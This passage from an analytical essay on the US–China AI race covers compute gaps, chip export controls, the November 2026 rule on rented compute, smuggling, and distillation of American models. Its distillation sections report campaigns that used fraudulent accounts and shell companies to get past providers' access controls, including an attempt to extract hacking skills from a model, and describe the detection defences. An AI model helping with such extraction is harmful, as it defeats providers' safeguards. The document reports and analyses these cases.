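A developer can partly offset a shortage of compute by using it more efficiently, but this closes the gap only if rivals with more compute don't make the same efficiency gains. Epoch AI examined whether this condition holds for inventing new methods, copying the leaders' methods, and learning from the leaders' models.

Epoch AI doubts that inventing new methods favours the poorer developers. Scarcity encourages them to take risks on ideas that save compute, and DeepSeek has produced several good ones. But the leaders can run more experiments and hire more of the best people. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek, and the gap is still about two to one after adjusting for living costs. Some methods, including the transformer, also save proportionally more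 compute in larger training runs, which helps whoever trains the largest models.

The leader can also copy the follower, especially when the follower publishes its models. Even a follower that knew on release day exactly how a new model worked would need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leader kept improving. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which would make little sense if they could simply copy what works.

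Distillation favours the follower, because only the follower has a stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI guesses that it reduces the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, but not tenfold. If it makes a follower's compute four times as effective, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips has 40% of the leader's effective compute, which is enough to stay close but not to lead.

An obvious objection is that the Chinese lag is too short for compute to matter this much. World AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI (2026), the institute behind the AI Index. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute, growing at that rate, would reach the leader's present amount after

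t = ln 10 / ln 3.3 ≈ 1.9 years

If better methods also made everyone's compute three times as effective each year, the wait would fall to about one year. A six-month lag would then mean that followers were making up a further factor of about three, or that their real shortage was less than tenfold. A factor of three is within the savings that Epoch AI expects from distillation, so the objection doesn't defeat the view, but it does show that nobody can infer the lag in models directly from the gap in chips.

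### How large the gap is

The size of the gap depends on whether one compares companies or countries. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI outspent them by even more. China's biggest companies have more compute than its start-ups, but they spend much less than their American counterparts. Brookings reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, and the four largest American data-centre companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

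*Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, tentatively estimates that sanctions also make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. It cites reports that these companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, which would buy roughly a sixth as much compute at those prices.

The national gap seems to be growing. The American share of newly acquired compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 蕃新聞's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of Epoch AI's data. In that summary, China's share is 18% by number of chips but only 10% by performance, so the average AI chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

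A Chinese estimate shows a much smaller gap. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering estimated that China had 21% of global computing capacity and the United States 46%, and expected China's share to reach 30% by 2030 (Li, 2026, *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). His estimate covers computing capacity in general, which probably includes ordinary servers. Epoch AI's figures are a better guide to who can train large models because they cover AI chips.

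A country's share of the world's AI compute doesn't show how much each of its developers has. Chinese companies rent chips outside China, and Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to the top developers. The American companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, but they use much of it for other products and customers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the world total.

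The largest sites are also mostly American. China had three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres that were running or under construction in July 2026, according to Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*. Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, has its flagship site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated from satellite images that Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

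Estimates of training compute for individual models are less certain. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek's R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, at about 4 × 10²⁵. This is again a tenfold difference, but the o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI built it on the older GPT-4o. By April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap in training compute between the two countries had grown, though not dramatically. More compute also does not guarantee a better model. Epoch AI suspects that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size.

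### Huawei's chips and Nvidia's

Nvidia, an American company, supplies more than 60% of the world's AI compute. Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) compared the two companies' leading chips in mid-2025.

| | Nvidia B200 | Huawei Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 2,250 trillion | 752 trillion |
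| Memory | 192 GB | 128 GB |
| Speed of reading memory | 8.0 TB per second | 3.2 TB per second |
| Speed of links to other chips | 1,800 GB per second | 540 GB per second |

The slow links between chips matter most in training, because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results and each one sits idle while it waits for data. In DeepSeek's tests, Huawei's 910C reached only about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Developers also complain that Huawei's software is unstable and poorly documented. ByteDance and Tencent therefore planned to use Huawei chips to serve customers and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

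Huawei's low chip output is a bigger problem for it than the speed of its chips. Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while China legally imported about a million chips from Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output in 2026 to provide less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia's. Without access to foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028, because Nvidia's output is growing quickly.

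Huawei has nevertheless overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, at least by the chips' rated speeds, according to Epoch AI. Huawei moved ahead because of a pause in official sales to China by Nvidia, which had been the main supplier.

### How the export controls work

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Exporters need a licence for any chip above certain performance limits. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips for China, including the H800, on which DeepSeek trained R1. The government later required a licence for another of these chips, the H20. The rules also cover chips made in Taiwan, because the United States claims authority over foreign products that depend on American technology.

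Export controls on chipmaking equipment make it hard for China to produce its own AI chips. The machines that print the finest circuits come almost entirely from the Dutch company ASML, and Chinese manufacturers can't buy the best of them. Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, has to use less suitable machines, and fewer than half its advanced chips work, compared with about 90% at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. IFP, an American think tank, considers the equipment controls the main reason that Chinese companies can't produce AI chips at scale.

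Controls limit the number of chips in a country. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that China still produces competitive models because a country with few chips can gather enough for one impressive model. A shortage does more harm to other work, such as running experiments and serving millions of users. RAND also criticises American officials for acting months late, which let chips well suited to running models continue to reach China.

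Renting chips abroad was the largest legal way round the controls. For example, a Chinese company could send its data to a centre in Malaysia, train a model on Nvidia chips there and bring the model home without importing the chips. Epoch AI described this arrangement as generally permitted, subject to some restrictions on users and purposes. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Kimi K3. Kimi K3, the model that brought China closest to the American leaders in July 2026, is therefore poor evidence that a developer can do without American chips.

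### The November 2026 rule

A Commerce Department rule on rented computing power took effect on 19 November 2026. The department's export-control bureau said the purpose was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip exports (BIS 2026).

Anyone who supplies advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than a set amount of compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or certain other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per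 second and scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s.

By the standards of large models, 760 H100s provide very little computing power. Running for three months at 40% of their rated speed, they would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over half of Epoch AI's estimate for R1. A Chinese company can still rent enough computing power to run a modest service or adapt an existing model, but not enough to train a new model near the frontier.

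The limit applies across data centres that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting one customer's job among linked buildings. It also applies when an operator acquires chips for a permitted purpose and later turns them over to Chinese customers. Data centres that already provided more than the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

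The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the government fears that traders there will pass them on to China. Companies with American headquarters are largely exempt. The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, an unenforced plan to license chip exports worldwide.

Enforcement will be difficult because the licence requirement depends on what a supplier knows about a data centre's eventual customers. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the government's statements about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable. But data centre operators started to react within days. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) mentions Asian operators looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. The hourly price of Nvidia's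 B300 fell by 7% between the end of October and late November, which is consistent with Chinese customers leaving, though prices also move for other reasons.

### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that Z.ai was late with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. Z.ai had planned to release it in November, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' version of the report. It then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new restrictions could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected that losing all its overseas compute would lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months to a year or more. KIberblick calculates that Kimi K4 would in that case arrive in mid-2027.

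These reports fit the compute view, but the American developers were also tightening their blocks on distillation at the time. One of Reuters' sources said that better safeguards against distillation had contributed to GLM-5.5's delay. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot had started distilling those companies' models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out.

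Z.ai was already missing its November target when the rule took effect, and data centres already serving Chinese customers still had three months to get a licence, so the rule can hardly have caused much of the delay so far. It also can't explain much of the gap that opened on the Artificial Analysis index between late October and early December. The estimates for 2027 are more relevant to compute, but they are forecasts by unnamed insiders, whose companies benefit if the rule looks harmful enough to relax.

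The two causes also make each other worse. A developer that can no longer distil a stronger model has to do more of its own reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of compute. A chip shortage that Z.ai or Moonshot could tolerate while they had good access to Claude might become serious without it.

On 23 November, Z.ai responded to its shortage of computing power by releasing GLM-5.4, which reuses an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion. If outside tests confirm this, the design will have made up for a large part of the shortage, at least until competitors adopt it.

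### Smuggled chips and legal sales

Chinese developers have more compute than official sales can account for. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

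Smuggling on this scale is a serious failure of the controls, but it isn't strong evidence against the compute view. Chinese buyers would be unlikely to take the legal risk if efficient methods were a good substitute for chips. The smuggling does weaken the common argument that DeepSeek and others nearly caught up despite the controls, because they used a good deal of hardware that the controls should have kept out. They also used rented chips, which the smuggling estimate doesn't include.

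Legal sales could reduce the gap more quickly than smuggling. The American government has moved towards letting Nvidia sell China the H200, a much better chip than the H20. The best unrestricted chip had been 23.6 times as powerful as the best chip that restricted countries could buy, and such a change in policy could reduce this to 3.54 times, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026).

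The reduction would not last unless the government kept raising the limit. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's best chips at 16-bit operations doubles every 1.43 years. If that continued and the permitted chip stayed the same, the ratio would rise from 3.54 to almost 6 within a year. The number of chips sold also matters. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, an exporter of H200s has to show that its sales won't reduce the supply for American customers.

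Supporters of legal sales argue that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia and slow Huawei's growth. IFP replies that the equipment controls already prevent Huawei from meeting demand, and that Beijing will reserve part of the market for Chinese chips whatever Nvidia sells. If IFP is right, sales would add to China's compute without delaying Huawei much.

### Training on Chinese chips

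LongCat 2.0, which Meituan trained only on Chinese chips, is direct evidence against the idea that Chinese developers need American hardware. Such training was already possible on a smaller scale. iFLYTEK's Spark 3.5, from January 2024, was reportedly the first language model trained entirely on Chinese hardware, but Nvidia chips remained the normal choice. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that more than 90% had been trained on Western hardware.

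Meituan's LongCat 2.0 disproves the claim that nobody can train a large model without Nvidia chips. It is weaker evidence against the claim that compute keeps American developers ahead. The Chinese models nearest the top of the Artificial Analysis index in the second half of 2026 came from Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and MiniMax. Developers can also train on slower chips by spending more time and money, so it matters how much more of each Meituan needed than it would have with Nvidia chips.

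China is building larger clusters. In September, Li (2026) described in *GT Economic Investigates* a visit to the Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou, China's first cluster of 100,000 domestically made AI chips. If used only to generate tokens, it could meet 5% to 10% of China's demand for them. Li, who writes for the state newspaper Global Times, thinks the race may depend on electricity, which is abundant in China but hard for American data centres to get.

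Electricity could slow American construction, but China's shortage of good chips looks like the tighter limit for the next few years. Horinger has plenty of power yet only 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, because its chips do less computing with the same amount of power.

### Whether the controls made Chinese developers more efficient

Some critics think that the controls have backfired by forcing Chinese companies to do more with less computing power. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found some evidence for this. After the controls of October 2022, Chinese researchers shifted their attention, relative to American ones, towards compressing models, running them efficiently and adapting them with little compute.

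They also counted "forks", the copies programmers make of a public software project to change it. Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks of Chinese-associated language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project, compared with 0.012 for American-associated ones. The difference was largest around controls that directly limited access to chips. They connect this to a wider move towards open models, which the American government cannot shut off.

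The timing suggests that the controls were the cause, but doesn't prove it. Chinese companies had other reasons to favour cheap and open models in these years, including official encouragement, customers who pay less, and the success of DeepSeek. A rise of about one fork per project every seven weeks is also a small change in behaviour, though much larger than the American one.

Even if the critics are right, efficient methods help China catch up only if American developers don't use them too, and Chinese companies publish many of their methods. Efficiency does help a company offer good models at low prices and win users, so the critics' argument supports a forecast about adoption better than one about who will have the most capable model.

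### What would refute the view

The clearest refutation would be a developer with about a tenth of the leaders' compute holding first place for a year on tests with private questions. A few weeks would not be enough, because even Epoch AI allows that a big new method could briefly outweigh a shortage of chips. The developer's compute would also have to be known with some confidence, or supporters of the view could attribute any success to smuggled or rented chips.

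If a developer trained a leading model on Huawei chips, and Huawei had managed to produce enough of them, computing power would still determine who leads, and only the export controls would have failed.

The November rule offers a more practical test. If the government enforces it, Chinese developers will lose much of their rented compute during 2027 while American data centres continue to grow. If the compute view is right, the lag should then lengthen. If the lag on an unchanged set of tests were still four to eight months at the end of 2027, without large new chip sales or a surge in smuggling, compute would matter much less than Epoch AI and Anthropic think.

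A longer lag would be harder to interpret, because the blocks on distillation may also be contributing to it. Comparing Chinese companies with each other would help. Better blocks should slow every company that relied on American models, wherever its chips are, while the loss of rented compute should mainly slow companies like Moonshot that trained abroad.

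## The view that followers close every gap within months

Chinese developers have never held first place on Epoch AI's index, but between 2023 and the end of 2025 they were never more than 14 months behind. Some people take this record as the best guide to the future. They expect any lead to last only a few months, until ideas, staff and the outputs of the best models reach competitors, and they think a shortage of chips slows a follower down without stopping it.

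A follower's advantage begins with knowing that something is possible. Training a model to reason at length was an unproven idea until OpenAI released o1, after which rivals only had to work out how to do it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first did. For example, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months and with little public information.

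A follower skips the leader's failed experiments. Suppose a leader tests twenty ideas at equal cost and two of them work. A follower that knows which two can test only those, at a tenth of the cost. Real followers save less, because they rarely know every detail that made an idea work.

China has plenty of people who can apply a published method. In a Carnegie Endowment sample of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Researchers also take what they know to new employers, although they join the richest developers as well as leave them.

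Training data may spread in a similar way. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* relays an off-the-record, unconfirmed account from people at Chinese developers. They said a leading American developer pays a data vendor about $10 million for a set of expert-labelled examples and gets one or two months of exclusive use. Chinese companies then buy part of the same set for $1–2 million. If they need another three months to train on it, they will be four or five months behind, however good their researchers are. If accurate, the account would help explain why the lag might stay at a few months.

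### Inventing, copying and learning from stronger models

According to Epoch AI, a developer that is short of compute can get more out of what it has in three ways. It can invent better methods faster than the leaders do, copy the leaders' methods, or use the leaders' models to improve its own.

A follower can get ahead only by inventing faster than the leader, because any method it copies is one the leader already has. Learning from a stronger model helps less as the follower's own model approaches it in ability, and by then the leader has usually built something better. Copying and learning can still affect who comes first, because a follower that is close behind needs a smaller invention to pass the leader.

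Past inventions give little reason to expect followers to invent faster than leaders. OpenAI and Google, which have always had a lot of compute, developed modern transformer language models, reasoning models and the scaling laws that predict how a model improves with size. DeepSeek's best-known inventions are more modest. MLA reduces the memory a model needs while it writes, and GRPO reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning by comparing several attempts at the same problem. DeepSeek published both, which made them useful to everyone, including the leaders.

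The case that followers close every gap within months rests mainly on copying and on learning from stronger models. Since early 2026, the debate has been almost entirely about the second.

### How distillation works

In its original form, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, distillation uses the teacher's probabilities. At each position in a text, the developer adjusts the student to reduce

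L = −Σ p(v) × log q(v)

where the sum runs over every possible token v, p(v) is the probability that the teacher gives to the token, and q(v) is the probability that the student gives to it. If the teacher thinks one word 60% likely and another 30% likely, the student learns both figures. It therefore gets more from each sentence than it would from the sentence alone.

A company that only rents access to a model gets the model's text but not the full set of probabilities. It has to treat p as 1 for the token that the teacher wrote and 0 for all the others, which leaves the same calculation as in ordinary pretraining. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open American model Olmo 3, therefore prefers to call the practice "training on synthetic data". His Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is the most careful public assessment of how much it helps.

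The most useful text is the *reasoning trace*, the working that a model writes before it answers, because a student model trained on it can imitate the steps instead of having to work them out from the answer alone. American developers now mostly hide their models' traces or show only a summary.

DeepSeek supplied good evidence of how much a student can learn when it released R1. It trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, with these results, as Epoch AI reports them:

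| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

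The largest student comes within ten points of the teacher on all three tests. The smallest still does well on MATH but poorly on GPQA. GPQA questions have four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%, and the smallest student scores only nine points higher. It probably learned how to work through familiar kinds of problem but had too few parameters to store much scientific knowledge.

This kind of training needs little data. Epoch AI estimates about 4 billion tokens for R1, one five-thousandth of a pretraining run of 20 trillion tokens. The saving in compute depends heavily on the test. Without a teacher, a developer would need hundreds of times as much pretraining, or more, to reach the same MATH score, but only several times as much to reach the same GPQA score. Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving across broad capabilities is based on weaker evidence. For example, Olmo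 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, but distillation was only one of the reasons.

### What a follower still has to do itself

Alibaba had already pretrained the student models in the table on trillions of tokens, and distillation does not replace that pretraining.

Training on another model's outputs does not replace large-scale reinforcement learning. A model has to learn from its own attempts, because the training is meant to correct its particular mistakes. Lambert notes that generating these attempts uses most of the computing power, and that a developer can't substitute another model's text for them. A stronger model can still do some of the surrounding work, such as writing tasks and grading answers.

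Using a teacher model's outputs well is also harder than collecting them. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher makes a particular student model worse, for reasons they did not foresee. Interconnects describes distillation as a research problem, one that Chinese developers are probably very good at because they have had so much reason to practise.

Distilled models may also look better than they are. Epoch AI warns that they tend to do well on the tests their developers had in mind and less well elsewhere, and gives OpenAI's "mini" models as an example. This may help explain why GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro had such similar scores in CAISI's tests, good on well-known benchmarks and poor on PortBench. Both may have learned much of what they know from a stronger model, one honestly and one covertly. But small models trained without a stronger model's help might show the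 same pattern, so the similarity is only weak evidence of distillation.

Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was once better than its larger Opus, which he attributes largely to Anthropic having distilled Sonnet well from versions of Opus. This is a fair objection to the claim that a developer can never get ahead by learning from a stronger model. But Anthropic got that result by choosing data well and iterating quickly, and a Chinese developer that did the same would owe its lead to its own improvements.

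### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, which it does not sell in China. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

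Lambert estimated that the exchanges by Moonshot and MiniMax totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is far more than the 20 billion tokens in the equivalent training set for Olmo 3. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter. He had expected distillation to become less important as reinforcement learning took over.

The numbers then grew much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributed campaigns to seven Chinese developers. It gave counts for five of them, but over periods of different lengths, so the daily averages in the last column are fairer to compare.

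| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

In July, DeepSeek was holding 150,000 exchanges every four or five hours, as many as Anthropic had attributed to it in total in February. Lambert's judgement that DeepSeek's use was negligible was reasonable at the time but no longer holds. According to the report, the other two developers, SenseTime and MiniMax, obtained other people's conversations with Claude. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors. MiniMax resold access to American models through a shell company, and Anthropic believes it set up this service to collect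 the conversations that passed through it.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of training data, however. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and study model designs. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work, and that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days. If this is true, anyone who tested these models through the companies' own services could have been partly testing Claude. Tests of downloaded weights, like CAISI's of GLM-5.2, avoid this problem.

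In an April memo, the White House accused mainly Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. They alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

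A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the claims "groundless and legally unsound", EconoTimes reports. TechRadar reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations and said China takes the protection of intellectual property seriously.

The legal part of the ministry's answer has some merit. Distillation is not illegal and is common in other countries, as Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes. American developers' terms of service forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, but Lambert knows of no action against the many smaller developers who have probably done so. The alleged fraud, such as the use of false identities and stolen payment cards, is a stronger ground for complaint.

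The factual half is harder to believe because Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and wants tighter export controls, and outsiders can't check how it traced the accounts. But Reuters reached a similar conclusion after reviewing more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese ones. Large-scale distillation almost certainly took place. This evidence doesn't establish the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, because a count of tokens or exchanges doesn't show how much better the resulting models became.

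### How American developers defend their models

Developers defend their models by looking for patterns of use that no ordinary customer would produce, such as thousands of accounts sending variations of one request. They ask suspicious customers to prove their identity, and they share what they learn with each other and with cloud companies. They also hide or summarise their models' reasoning to make the outputs less useful for training.

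In October Anthropic announced in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new measures had cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%, though it described the evidence as early. The measures seem to cause honest customers little trouble. Some had to update their software, and EconoTimes reports that the filters could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

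The difference between 90% and 99% matters. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges over three months fell by 90%, 15 million would remain, nearly as many as the total that alarmed Anthropic in February. A 99% fall would leave 1.5 million. Anthropic can also measure only the distillation it detects on its own models, and Moonshot had reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models by late November.

The surest defence against distillation is not to release a model widely. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public cannot use. Z.ai tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, but gave up when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results and turned to weaker targets. Distillation therefore brings a follower closer to the best model it can access, which may be some way behind the best model in existence. But withholding a model loses the leader sales,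 and Lambert doubts that any leading developer will stop selling access to its models for long.

### How one open release lifts many developers

When a Chinese developer publishes a strong model, dozens of others gain from it at once. They can take the model as a starting point and skip pretraining, or copy its design from the accompanying paper. They can also run it on their own computers and use it to train their own models, with full access to its reasoning and probabilities and no account that could be banned.

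People in Beijing told AI Proem in early 2026 that many Chinese developers had organised their work around DeepSeek's releases. DeepSeek published a base model near the frontier, and the others closed the remaining gap with post-training. One person said that a team could spend months on its own experiments and still do worse than if it had waited for DeepSeek's next release. According to these sources, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 built on DeepSeek V3, and Z.ai's GLM-5 built on DeepSeek V3.2.

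AI Proem treats those claims as unverified, and there are good reasons to think they exaggerate. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on about 15 trillion additional tokens of text and images, roughly what many developers use for a whole pretraining run. Z.ai built its own system for reinforcement learning. Kimi and GLM models have also often beaten DeepSeek's on the Artificial Analysis index, which would be odd if everyone were waiting for DeepSeek. By July 2026 Moonshot had concentrated on pretraining and come closer to the American leaders than any other Chinese developer.

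Even so, the sharing makes a leader's secrets much harder to keep. If one Chinese company distils a new Claude model and publishes the result, every other company can learn from that result without querying Claude. A defence that stops nine distillers out of ten may therefore only delay those nine until the tenth releases its weights. Commercial links have a similar effect, since Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through the same pool of accounts that Alibaba was using.

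American developers can learn from open releases too, so sharing helps Chinese companies keep up with each other more than it helps them catch up with the leaders. Sharing also depends on companies choosing to publish. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after R1, citing DeepSeek's example, but Epoch AI noted in April that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases. If the strongest Chinese developers follow Alibaba, the weaker ones will fall behind first.

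### Catching up on a leaderboard

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, looked for catching up in a much larger set of models. They used the Arena site's ratings, which come from users' votes between pairs of answers, for 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. The ratings cover separate categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. For each new release, they compared how far the developer had been behind the best rival in a category with how much it then improved there:

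improvement = β × gap + adjustments

The adjustments allow for each developer's usual progress in a category and for each category's general progress in that quarter. The estimate of β was 0.48, meaning that a developer ten points further behind in a category improved by 4.8 points more at its next release. The pattern held clearly for ten of the twelve developers with enough releases to test, and it remained after a further adjustment for each model's overall strength.

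The rest of the field also moved closer to the leader. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's advantage over the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and its advantage over the fiftieth shrank by 66%.

These results fit the view that followers close gaps, but Raman and colleagues say they can't establish the cause. Developers may copy the leader in their weak categories, train on its outputs, or put more effort into areas where they look bad. Early improvements may also be easier than later ones. The data cover developers in general, not just Chinese ones, and Arena votes are a weak guide to difficult work, where the gaps are wider.

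A catch-up effect of this kind doesn't imply that followers ever draw level. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the leader gains 20 points more in each round than a follower would with no gap to close, and that the follower recovers 0.48 of its gap each time. The gap stops changing when the two cancel out:

0.48 × gap = 20, so gap ≈ 42 points

The follower then improves just as fast as the leader and stays 42 points behind. If the leader speeds up, the gap grows until the follower is improving just as fast again. This looks much more like the history of Chinese and American models than a race in which every gap closes.

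### How much of the catch-up comes from distillation

The arithmetic that turned a shortage of compute into a delay can give a rough answer. If the leaders' effective compute grows about tenfold a year, counting both chips and methods, a developer that loses a saving of s-fold falls behind by a further

log₁₀(s) years

A twofold saving in compute from distillation would shorten the Chinese developers' lag by 3.6 months, and a fourfold saving would shorten it by 7.2 months. On the same assumptions, a tenfold shortage of compute would put them a year behind. They have been four to eight months behind, so they have made up four to eight months of that year. Distillation could account for anything from about half to nearly all of the time they have made up.

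The lower half of that range seems more likely. Distillation mainly saves work in post-training, while the formula assumes that it makes all of a developer's compute more effective. Lambert also doubts that distillation was crucial to the Chinese developers' post-training or that anyone could measure its effect in months. The companies that distilled most have not done best. From May to July, Alibaba held over six times as many exchanges with Claude as Moonshot did, yet Moonshot's models ranked higher on the Artificial Analysis index in the second half of the year. Alibaba did better on the Arena, where style matters more.

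A fair guess is that Chinese developers would be three or four months further behind without distillation. An effect of that size would support Anthropic's claim in February that Chinese developers' advances depend "in significant part" on what they extract from American models. Distillation would still not be the core of what they do, since without it they would have their own pretraining, their reinforcement learning, and the methods they invent, copy and share.

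The defences that Anthropic introduced in the autumn of 2026 could show how important distillation was. Models released before the end of the year probably used data collected before then, so the effect should appear during 2027. Anthropic says the distillation campaigns mostly targeted coding, tool use and long tasks on a computer. If distillation was important, Chinese models should lose more ground in those areas than in science or general knowledge, and Alibaba should lose more than Xiaomi. The chip rule of November 2026 will slow some of the same companies, but there is no reason to expect it to produce this pattern.

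If the lag hardly changes, supporters of this view will have a strong argument that followers don't need the leaders' outputs, provided they can first show that the blocks worked. Chinese developers might have switched to learning from another American model, or from an open-weight model that had already learned Claude's capabilities.

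## The view that a newcomer's breakthrough can overturn the ranking

Some people expect a company outside the leading group to pass the leaders by finding something they lack, since a developer that only copies them ends up close behind. They think better methods now matter more than extra chips, and that nobody can predict which company will find the next improvement. If they are right, a single release could change the ranking, as DeepSeek's R1 seemed to do.

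### Why methods might outweigh chips

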